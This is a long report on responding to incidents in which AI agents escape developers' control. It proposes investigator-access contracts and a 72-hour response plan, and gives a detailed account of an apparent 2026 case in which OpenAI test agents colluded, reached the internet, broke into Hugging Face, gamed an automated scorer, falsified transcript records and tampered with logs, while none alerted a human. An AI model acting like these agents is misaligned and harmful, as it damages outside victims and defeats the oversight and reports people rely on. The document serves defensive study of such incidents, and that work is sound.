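| Staff | Any employee can talk to the team in private without permission. The developer cannot punish anyone for giving the team information about the incident, even if the information is confidential. |
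| The team's own security | The team works on the developer's machines where possible, removes only what it lists, and reports any breach of its own systems to the developer within 24 hours. |

The visa case shows why developers should keep logs for 12 months. Anthropic told the State Department about the first application at least 130 days after the model filed it. With logs kept for only 90 days, investigators might have had none to read about that application. Keeping logs for longer is also cheap. A billion transcripts averaging 200,000 words, at six bytes a word, would take up 1.2 million gigabytes and cost $24,000 a month to store at 2 cents a gigabyte.

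Developers need to preserve models as well as logs. In a July update on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal prototype involved and restricted researchers' access to it. These steps contain the model without destroying it, but investigators also need a way to run it in isolation.

The scope clause differs most from current practice. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose which dates METR's investigators could cover. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for further access, and Transluce can appeal only to OpenAI's executives and the board committee. A developer that chooses the dates may leave out an earlier warning in good faith, because it does not yet know which earlier events matter.

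If the fee is fixed, a developer does not pay more for reporting an incident. Five developers sharing the team's annual cost of $7.4 million would pay about $1.5 million each. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although it accepts free use of their models. It can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but a permanent response service should not depend on donors.

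A contract would also make investigators less dependent on developers' goodwill. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that staff worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this worry affected their judgement calls during editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. A contractual right to return would give investigators less reason to worry.

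The exception for legal advice should be narrow. Otherwise, a developer could have its lawyers run the internal inquiry and then argue that everything the inquiry produced is privileged. The exception should protect the lawyers' advice but still give the team access to the underlying logs.

### Staff who talk to investigators

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR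 was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he did it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Either way, an OpenAI employee who gets a call from an investigator now has a reason to hesitate. That reason is more obvious if the researchers followed the rules, but even if they broke them, the rules left room for a serious misunderstanding about what staff may tell an evaluator the company was working with.

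Existing protections leave a gap for employees who report to the response team. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy prohibits retaliation, provides an anonymous hotline and confirms that employees can report to government agencies. But METR is not a government agency, and a response team housed at an independent research centre might not count as one either. The contract therefore has to name the team as a permitted recipient of reports and require that every employee receive a copy of the clause.

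The protection should cover only what an employee tells the team. A researcher who also sent the training code to a rival could still lose her job. If the developer wants to dismiss someone who has spoken to the team, the arbitrator should first check that the conversation was not the reason, while the employee stays on full pay. Otherwise a developer could fire a witness for a minor breach of the information rules that it would normally overlook.

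### Developers' objections

Developers are right that an investigation could expose valuable secrets. Raw reasoning and training methods can help a rival catch up, and an investigator may later work for one. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company, and OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods. Keeping the evidence at the developer's site also helps. But much of what the public needs to know would not reveal such secrets. The victim of a break-in already has its own server logs, and the date when a developer noticed the break-in would not help anyone train a model.

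Users' privacy is a stronger objection when an incident involves customers. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and divorces, and they did not agree to let investigators read those conversations. The team should search the transcripts with software first, open only those that match, and hide names unless identity matters. The draft's 12-month rule excludes customers' conversations to protect their privacy. Transcripts of internal tests usually contain no customers' conversations, but if an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, its transcript may include patients' records.

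Some evidence is dangerous in itself. A transcript may contain a working attack on an unpatched system, and a model without safeguards might help someone make a weapon. The team can limit who has access to such evidence and have logins expire at the end of each shift. It should tell the owner of a vulnerable system about the flaw before publishing anything.

Developers can also point to investigators' own lapses. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, a researcher put an AI-written application on a personal cloud server in March, and a flaw in the application silently turned off its login. An attacker asked an agent on the server for its access key and got it. For three weeks, the attacker used public models with about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR. METR often saw heavy usage and strange error messages during large evaluations, and it had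 no way to set a spending limit on the key.

The second incident came closer to exposing developers' secrets. In May, while hackers were probing METR's systems, a bug in its public transcript viewer made some unpublished data accessible. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but someone had accidentally included output from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes no attacker reached the data.

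METR sorts company data into four classes, from published results to business secrets and training details, and keeps the two most sensitive behind internal barriers. The barriers worked in March because the researcher whose key was stolen had no access to sensitive material, but they failed in May because sensitive data was in the wrong place. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and added spending alerts. These changes are sensible, but a small nonprofit will struggle to match the security of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

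That is the best argument for making investigators work on the developer's machines, but the developer could then watch what they search for, learn whom they suspect and prepare its answers. The contract should let the developer's security staff record that files were opened or copied, but keep the investigators' searches and notes from the developer's managers and lawyers until the report is published.

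## The first 72 hours

Once a team is on call and the developer has signed an access agreement, the response to a serious incident follows seven steps, some of them at the same time:

1. Confirm within an hour that the report is probably true.
2. Name one person to lead the response, in the same hour.
3. Freeze the evidence, starting with whatever will disappear first.
4. Choose a containment measure, and change it as facts arrive.
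5. Warn the people affected as soon as there is something they can act on.
6. Notify the government by the deadline for the incident's severity level.
7. Decide what to say in public, and publish a short statement within a day.

Preserving evidence often conflicts with containing the incident, because switching off a machine erases its memory. The team should not delay warnings while it decides how to handle this conflict.

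### The ten key practices

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the ten voluntary practices in their October guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that the practices especially concern unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The table's last column suggests what each practice should give a team in an emergency.

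| Stage | Practice | What it should give responders |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | A quick way to cut the agent off, and a record of where it went |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | A rehearsed plan, and an address where victims can report |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | An early alert |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Some assurance that the agent has not altered the alerts or logs |
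| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Transcripts, logs and copies of memory |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Ended runs and cancelled credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | A rule that agents stay off until someone has tested the repair |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | A contact at each victim who can fix the flaw |
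| Report | 9. Notify government | One call to an official who is on duty |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | A statement that the developer can correct later |

Preparation largely determines what a team can do during an incident. The agencies want developers to send an agent's internet traffic through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted sites where possible. An engineer can then cut off the agent's internet access in one place, and the gateway's log shows which sites it has contacted. The agencies also recommend single-use machines, which the developer discards after one task. A team can suspend such a machine without interrupting anyone else's work. But automatic discarding also destroys evidence, so the developer needs a switch that stops it.

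Developers should also map in advance where an agent could leave something that outlasts its run, and how it could copy the model's weights or run the model unobserved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one of OpenAI's test runs, an internal model found key material left behind by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator login. A team that cancelled only the logins it already knew about would have missed the new one.

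The guidance also recommends a written policy on how to respond to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it automatically. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in pausing and restarting projects, once they have been told the risks. This could badly slow the first hour if a developer applied it to every run, so executive involvement should be required only for pausing and restarting whole projects.

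The agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to do almost that during testing, because there was too much data for people to read. A simple alarm that goes off whenever a test machine contacts an unlisted address would catch less, but an agent could not use persuasion to prevent an alert.

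Developers should have both a cyber-response firm and an AI research organisation under contract before an incident. Johnson reports that critics question why Anthropic and OpenAI depend on small research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research instead of established cyber-response firms. The critics have a point about the first three days, because copying the memory of several hundred machines is routine work for a forensics firm. Developers still need research organisations to help explain an agent's reasoning, which forensics firms don't routinely do.

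### Confirming the report and naming a lead

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts alerts into real incidents, approved activity that looks like an incident, and false alarms. To tell them apart, the duty engineer has to establish whether one of the developer's agents probably did what the report describes, but not yet why. She can compare the time and network address in the report with the list of running jobs, and check whether anyone had approved a security test. She should also ring the sender back on a number from their organisation's own website, because a forged report could trick a developer into shutting down a service. If she still can't tell after an hour, the team should treat the report as true.

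The NSA (2026) lists three kinds of harm from control incidents, and each suggests a different first step. If an agent is using a forbidden network route, an engineer can block the route. If it is moving sensitive data, the team also has to find out where the copies went. If it has broken into someone's system, the owner needs to know which flaw it used. The agency's press release describes control incidents as having "real-world impacts", but the guidance doesn't require any effect on outsiders. The duty engineer should use the guidance's wider definition, since nobody knows what the effects are in the first hour.

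The lead should not be the manager of the test that went wrong, because that manager has an interest in what the investigation finds. A deputy leads the other shift, and a third person records each decision with its time and reason, because people who have slept little for two nights have trouble remembering what they believed earlier.

### Freezing the evidence

An agent's most recent reasoning and notes may exist only in the working memory of the machine running it, and they disappear when the power goes off. The team should save memory first, then the machine's disk, then the central logs. Most modern data centres can suspend a virtual machine, which stops it and writes its memory to disk. The access agreement requires the developer to halt deletion and keep the model. The developer should also save the agent's instructions and tool settings, because the run can't be repeated without them.

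For each copy, the team calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. It then stores the copies where no agent can access them. A matching hash shows that a copy has not changed since the team collected it, but not that the original was accurate. In the Hugging Face case, METR and Redwood Research found that agents had tried to tamper with logs. Responders should therefore compare the agent's transcript with logs it could not reach, such as the cloud company's network records and the victim's server logs. If the server logs show forty logins and the transcript shows three, the transcript is incomplete or false.

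### Choosing a containment measure

O'Brien and colleagues set out a detailed list of containment measures, which they called "deployment corrections", drawing heavily on earlier work by Shevlane and others. They grouped the measures into restrictions on users, on how often people can use the model, on what it can do, on what people can use it for, and complete shutdown. The table adds two measures that matter more now: ending agents' runs and pausing training.

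| Measure | What it stops | Cost | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block accounts | Misuse by people the developer can identify | Small, unless it blocks innocent customers | Minutes |
| Limit features | One dangerous ability, such as browsing the web | Some customers' products stop working | Minutes to hours |
| Return to an earlier model | Behaviour that appeared with the new version | Customers lose newer abilities, and the old model may have the same fault | Hours, if the developer kept both versions |
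| End runs and cancel credentials | An agent that is acting now | Unfinished work, and anything held only in memory | New runs can start at once, but lost memory is gone for good |
| Withdraw the model | All use of the copies the developer hosts | Hospitals, banks and others lose a service they may rely on | Hours, though some customers may not return |
| Pause training | Agents acting during training, and further learning of the behaviour | Idle computers and a later release | Hours, from the last saved copy |

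A stronger measure can do less harm than a weaker one. Suppose a training run uses 50,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each. Pausing it for 72 hours would waste $7.2 million but hurt nobody outside the company. Withdrawing a popular model could interrupt emergency services within minutes.

The 2023 paper has good advice on limiting that damage. Developers should agree on fallbacks with safety-critical customers in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts that promise a minimum level of service should exempt emergencies, so that developers aren't under pressure to restore a dangerous model. Developers can also keep a list of essential customers who retain access when everyone else loses it.

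But partial measures can fail. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company cuts off everyone except a few essential customers, who still get unrelated answers to about 15 per cent of their requests. The security team's leader shuts the model down completely at about five in the morning, while the chief executive is asleep.

Three things have changed since 2023. O'Brien and colleagues wrote about models that customers were already using, whereas the best-known incidents of 2026 began in developers' own tests, where there were no customers to block. Agents also now hold passwords and keys, so ending a run may leave working credentials behind. Finally, withdrawing a model causes more disruption than it did for two chatbots among the paper's examples, Microsoft's Tay and Meta's Galactica, which almost nobody depended on when their makers withdrew them after 16 hours and three days respectively.

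The paper's list also includes destroying a model and its data. No team should do this in the first 72 hours, because the model is evidence. A developer can encrypt it instead, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

The team should choose the mildest measure that it is confident will stop the harm. If it isn't sure a mild measure will work, it should start with a stronger one and relax it later, at least when the stronger measure hurts only the developer. O'Brien and colleagues note that cyber teams sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to study him. Waiting makes less sense in a control incident, where there is nobody to identify and the developer already owns the machine the agent runs on.

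### When copies are out of reach

All these measures assume that the developer controls the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

Responders can still reduce harm after people have downloaded copies of a model. The site hosting the weights can remove them, which slows new downloads. Cloud companies can close the accounts of anyone running a harmful agent on their machines. Victims can fix the flaws the agent exploits and change any stolen passwords, which helps wherever the agent is running. None of these measures reaches a copy on a private computer that has not yet done anything noticeable.

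Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) offers a framework for the much worse case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly. It divides such incidents by cause. In accidental ones, control fails because systems interact too quickly or people have come to depend on them too much. In adversarial ones, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. It then sorts containment into three classes:

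| Class | Reach | If accidental | If adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to a single data centre | Automatic kill switches and required human approval | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Cloud regions and parts of the network | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators | Cutting networks and denying computing power |
| 2 | Power and other critical infrastructure | Shutdowns across several countries | The same, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse |

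For accidental incidents, the paper recommends circuit-breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices collapse. If the breaker itself fails, the systems should disconnect. For adversarial incidents, it recommends a series of deliberate steps, each needing higher authority than the last. Officials should keep each step in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. A containment measure's harm should be roughly proportional to the harm it prevents. The paper reserves a Class 2 shutdown for the most extreme threats because it could disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people.

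The paper acknowledges that it does not explain how responders would tell an accident from an adversary's actions. They probably couldn't in the first hours. A sensible default is to use a circuit-breaker first, because it has few downsides, and not reset it until someone has ruled out an adversary.

Its most useful rule for ordinary incidents is to neutralise the threat before lifting containment, because otherwise the incident can start again. For a developer, that means finding leftover keys, scheduled programs and extra copies before reconnecting anything and then restarting in a restricted "safe mode".

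The framework helps less when a model's weights are public. Class 1 measures work only on infrastructure that the authorities can find and control, and the paper warns that a capable system might spread to consumer devices. Copies may also be in several countries, and the paper leaves international coordination to later work. Shutting down a power grid to stop a harmful model running on a laptop would be disproportionate. For most incidents involving public weights, the realistic response is to protect the targets.

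### Whom to tell, and in what order

Responders should first notify the people who can still prevent harm. For an outage, O'Brien and colleagues propose contacting safety-critical customers first, then other businesses, then individual subscribers. After a break-in, responders should first call whoever can fix the vulnerability.

The developer's call to the victim should cover which systems the agent entered and when, which password or security flaw it used, what it changed, and whether it has stopped. The developer should also say what it doesn't know yet and when it will call again. The call doesn't have to explain the agent's behavior, because the victim can change a password without knowing why the agent used it.

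The government's first notice can contain the same facts, with the severity level and the name of the lead.

A first public statement needs only a few sentences saying what happened, what the developer has switched off, who is investigating and when the next update will come. It should leave out details of an unrepaired flaw. Saying "We have found no evidence that the agent took personal data" is risky because readers will take it to mean that no data was taken. The developer should also say what it has searched, for example two of nine servers.

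### An invented incident, hour by hour

Everything in this example is invented. Larkfield, an AI developer, is testing an unreleased agent on 60 machines. The agent's task is to cut the electricity bill of a simulated cold store. One copy of the agent logs into a real cold store, run by a company called Winterbrook, and raises the temperature setting in two rooms of vaccines from 4°C to 9°C. The vaccines have to stay between 2°C and 8°C.

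| Hour | Events |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | A Winterbrook technician sees the rooms warming, finds a login from Larkfield's network address and rings its incident line. She resets the temperature, but ten minutes later the setting goes back to 9°C. She switches both rooms to manual control. |
| 0:15 | Larkfield's duty engineer finds a test run that matches the address and time. She calls the outside response team, which names a lead. |
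| 0:20 | The engineer closes the gateway, cutting off 48 of the 60 machines, and halts automatic deletion. |
| 0:25 | **First decision:** what to do with the other 12 machines. |
| 1:00 | The lead rings Winterbrook's manager and the government's duty officer. Winterbrook stops deliveries from the two rooms and tells the clinics expecting them. |
| 4:00 | The team starts reading transcripts. |
| 5:00 | **Second decision:** whether Winterbrook should wipe its server. |
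| 7:00 | A copy of the server's memory shows that the agent also used a password belonging to the firm that maintains the cooling software. The lead rings that firm. |
| 10:00 | Temperature records show that the rooms never went above 7°C. Deliveries resume. |
| 12:00 | Larkfield publishes a short statement, which Winterbrook has seen. |
| 24:00 | Larkfield sends written notices to both companies and the government. |
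| 30:00 | A search of older transcripts shows that another copy of the agent logged into Winterbrook's system eight days earlier. Larkfield corrects its statement. |
| 72:00 | The agent is still off. The team hands the evidence to the root-cause investigators. |

The first decision is whether to switch off or suspend 12 machines that Larkfield rents from a cloud company, on a connection that bypasses the gateway. The cloud company can switch them all off immediately, but that would erase their memory. Suspending them would save the memory, but the company can suspend only two at a time, and each pair takes six minutes, so the last pair would keep running for another half an hour. The machines upload their transcripts once an hour, so switching them off could also lose up to an hour of each agent's record.

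The lead has the 12 agents switched off because they are all working on the same task as the one that entered Winterbrook, and any of them might be inside another company's system. She writes down what the team will lose and why. The 48 machines behind the gateway can no longer reach outside systems, so the team suspends them and keeps their memory. Larkfield could have avoided the choice by sending all its traffic through the gateway and uploading transcripts continuously.

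Five hours in, something on Winterbrook's server keeps raising the temperature, and the manager wants to wipe the machine at once. The lead recommends unplugging it from the network and copying its memory, which would take 40 minutes, before wiping the machine. The rooms are safe under manual control, so the delay takes little more than a technician's time. The server belongs to Winterbrook, so its manager has the final say, and he agrees. If the rooms had lacked manual control, he should have cut the power straight away.

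Without those 40 minutes, the maintenance firm might not have learned for days that the agent had one of its passwords.

### How responses go wrong

In practice, a developer may detect an incident long after hour zero. The Decoder reports that in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. The intrusion took two and a half days. Other cases may never come to light. According to Johnson, many of the companies' own researchers think it possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes happened over the summer of 2026. When a team arrives late, data in memory is usually gone, so the team should first save the logs due to be automatically deleted soonest. Then it should look for the earliest sign of trouble, since everything the agent touched after that may need checking.

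An early public account can also narrow the investigation. OpenAI defined the Hugging Face incident as running from 7 to 13 July, but the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research went back to 26 June. OpenAI also later reported compromised credentials on four more platforms. First accounts are often wrong, so neither change shows that the company was hiding anything. But once a company has publicly said that an incident lasted a week and had one victim, its staff have a reason not to look for activity outside those dates or for other victims. The lead should keep a list of rival explanations and the evidence that would decide between them, and the public statement should include a date by which the company will revise it.

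Companies also largely decide for themselves how much they eventually disclose. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did about the attack. Another developer could publish only a holding statement.

Victims are often the last to hear about an incident. Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. In a December opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the October guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed.

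The criticism is mostly fair. The guidance does tell developers to coordinate with affected parties and to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But it is voluntary and addresses the organisations that run the agents. A small company that finds an intruder on its server may not know that the intruder is an AI agent, or who runs it. The guidance also puts coordination with victims in the fifth stage, after recovery. The agencies don't intend the stages as a strict sequence, but a tired team working from a checklist may follow them in order.

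A one-page companion guide could tell victims to disconnect an affected machine but leave it switched on, copy its memory before wiping it, change any passwords it held, and call a single national number if the intruder might be an AI agent. The official who answers would ask the large developers to check their running jobs against the intruder's network address. The developer responsible would have to give the victim a list of everything its agent did on the victim's systems and the name of a contact reachable by phone.

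## A worked case: the investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, and the other was an internal research model trained to be unusually persistent. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of them found a way to message one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, these agents ran commands on 41 of the units that process Hugging Face users' datasets and downloaded four private collections of source code.

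### From May to the two reports

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, agents left each other messages on a shared internal service and later reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed both around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that they did not need to stop it |
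| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents knocked the service offline | OpenAI discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service and restarted its hacking tests |
| 8–10 July | Agents reached the internet again, set up a new message board and found Hugging Face users' login tokens exposed online | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
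| 19 July | Agents took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the test |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, told the company, and told the public a day later |
| 29 July–16 August | | Outside investigators made three visits to OpenAI |
| 26 August | | OpenAI and the investigators published separate reports |

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in a hacking test were using an internal service as a message board and as a route to other machines. But the leaders handling the outage on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were, or even that the board existed. The repair closed the routes the agents had used but did not change their reasons to look for new ones. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet six minutes after midnight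 (UTC).

The response on 19 July was also slow. OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's own systems. An on-call engineer with the authority to end runs on suspicion might have prevented some of that.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to publish a detailed account, a 23-page report released in late July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts that report with what OpenAI had released by then.

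### How the outside investigation worked

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They arrived at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July, 16 days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, so the case tests how quickly outsiders can establish the facts but not how well they can contain an incident. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice, and they spent six days on its premises in total.

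METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the service was rebuilt.

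OpenAI provided the evidence in stages. On the first visit, it provided about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. After the investigators asked for more, it added about 200 transcripts and then, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments of files, and together they made up more than 70,000 messages and files. On the second visit, the investigators traced a sample of messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them and found that most of those agents were missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it ran a simple search for every agent that had used the board, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

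The investigators could not have read them all themselves. Many were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, three people reading eight hours a day would have needed about 15 years. The investigators therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. Sol searched the full set for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a human, and picked out passages for people to check. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

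OpenAI supplied the computing, which METR valued at roughly $400,000, and raised the investigators' rate limit for its models tenfold. The response team budgeted earlier has $1.5 million a year for computing, software and equipment. At METR's valuation, that whole amount would pay for the computing in fewer than four such investigations, so the clause requiring developers to supply free computing is important.

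METR was free to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. It also withheld details of how it had trained and used the internal model. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report. The investigators also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

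### What the investigators established

About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The first figure is more reliable because it comes from a text search, which matched 1,196 transcripts, while the second depends on Sol's judgement of what counted as taking part. Neither figure includes agents that never used the board. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the internal model and the rest on Sol.

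The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated. They believed this after reading the research paper describing ExploitGym. They did not need the answers to the test, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. OpenAI had not included any check for cheating of this kind, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

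The evidence on motive is good but not conclusive. Sol reviewed 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 were looking for information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

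The agents also worked together rather than cheating separately. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and some agents ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the others. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but more than 90 per cent of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand joined in. Sol found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did, so a developer can't rely on one agent to report another.

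At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified records in which an agent appeared to run one command while a different one ran. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. Sol missed some cases that people later noticed, so the true number is probably higher.

### What they could not establish

METR does not know what ended most of the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that Sol had identified as its most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them, and OpenAI did not explain the stop in its report. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day, after activity had already fallen sharply. If the coordinators had kept running, its staff might have had a much harder time shutting the agents out.

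The investigators also could not rule out more skilful falsification, which would be hard to spot in the altered transcript. The message board could have been changed too, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the machines it ran on. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the messages but cannot rule it out. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Most estimates they could test were accurate to within a minute, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

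The investigators also could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had encrypted. They could read what the model had done in July, but they could not repeat the test to see how often it would do the same thing or whether clearer instructions would have stopped it.

### How OpenAI's account compares

Both reports attribute most of the activity to the internal model and say that impossible tasks helped to cause it. OpenAI provides the clearest evidence for the role of impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Both reports also found that the agents were trying to fool automated scoring much more than human reviewers.

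OpenAI's own account is the only source for the warnings it missed in May and June, the takeover of its systems on 19 July, and the explanation of how training contributed. OpenAI found that the internal model had sometimes earned rewards for cheating. In one exercise an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI says such behaviour became more common as training went on. That explanation is plausible, and OpenAI had little reason to invent something so embarrassing, but METR could not check it under the terms of its agreement. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, and OpenAI's report does not set out CrowdStrike's conclusions separately.

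Only the outside investigators gave the number of agents, and they also published many of the agents' messages. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt its researchers gave the agents and the example messages its staff had shown at Black Hat, a security conference. METR does summarise the prompt, in which the researchers told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

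The reports differ on the agents' motive, which affects what needs fixing. OpenAI writes that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online." If that were their only motive, keeping test answers off outside websites would remove much of the incentive. But it would do little to deter agents that already had the answers and were trying to find out how OpenAI would grade them.

The two reports also seem to conflict on falsified records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use, yet the transcripts it gave METR contained false entries. Both statements could be true if the monitors use a different record, or if OpenAI had not observed the cases METR found. Neither report resolves this, and the answer matters because OpenAI plans to rely more on monitoring.

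### Was it independent enough?

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that OpenAI, which built the model, chose both the investigators and the evidence they saw. OpenAI had the investigation cover the period from agents first gaining administrator access to the internal service to the last significant attack on Hugging Face. Those dates are a sensible way to define the attack, but they leave out the earliest warning and the later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. A narrow inquiry can also mislead people who hear only that independent experts investigated, since nobody asked these experts whether OpenAI had responded properly.

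Six days was too short for the investigators to absorb much of what Sol produced from three of its 12 searches, including the one on how agents evaded security checks. They discovered the falsified records only on the third visit, and Greenblatt said their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" once they had fuller data. If OpenAI had not invited them back after July, the public would have received a seriously incomplete account.

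Using Sol was the most awkward choice, since Sol agents had taken part in the attack. METR says Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent with stolen credentials proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case. It suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR found no sign that Sol had lied, but doubts it would have noticed if Sol had. Jackson and Ford report that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". An open-weight model from another developer, running on OpenAI's own machines, would have been a safer choice.

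Despite these criticisms, the alternative was probably no outside investigation at all. No law required OpenAI to admit anyone, and Jackson and Ford give it credit for doing so. METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent" and says OpenAI's staff were forthcoming. METR's judgement deserves some caution because, as its report acknowledges, it wanted developers to keep inviting investigators. But without the visits, the public would have had no count of the agents, a less accurate account of their motive and no reason to suspect that some transcripts were false. Those facts justify accepting limited access when nothing better is available, but not letting the company set the limits next time. Cotra herself said that the public should not have to depend on companies volunteering.

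The table sets out what a better agreement, better records or a larger team would have changed.

| Limit | Effect on the findings | What would have removed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI set the dates | No outside account of the warnings in May or the takeover on 19 July | Investigators who choose the dates, with an arbitrator for disputes |
| The seven questions excluded training, safeguards and OpenAI's response | The explanation of the cause and the missed warnings rests on OpenAI's word | Access to training records and internal incident reports |
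| Three people had six days | Much of Sol's analysis went unread, and nobody traced why the coordinators stopped | A larger team, including forensics specialists, with several weeks on site |
| Most transcripts arrived on the third visit | Earlier drafts missed the falsified records | A search for every agent on the board before the first visit |
| Sol did most of the analysis | Undetected errors and overly charitable summaries may remain | A second model from another developer, and more checking by people |
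| The internal model was unavailable | No measure of how often it would repeat the behaviour | An isolated copy that investigators could run |
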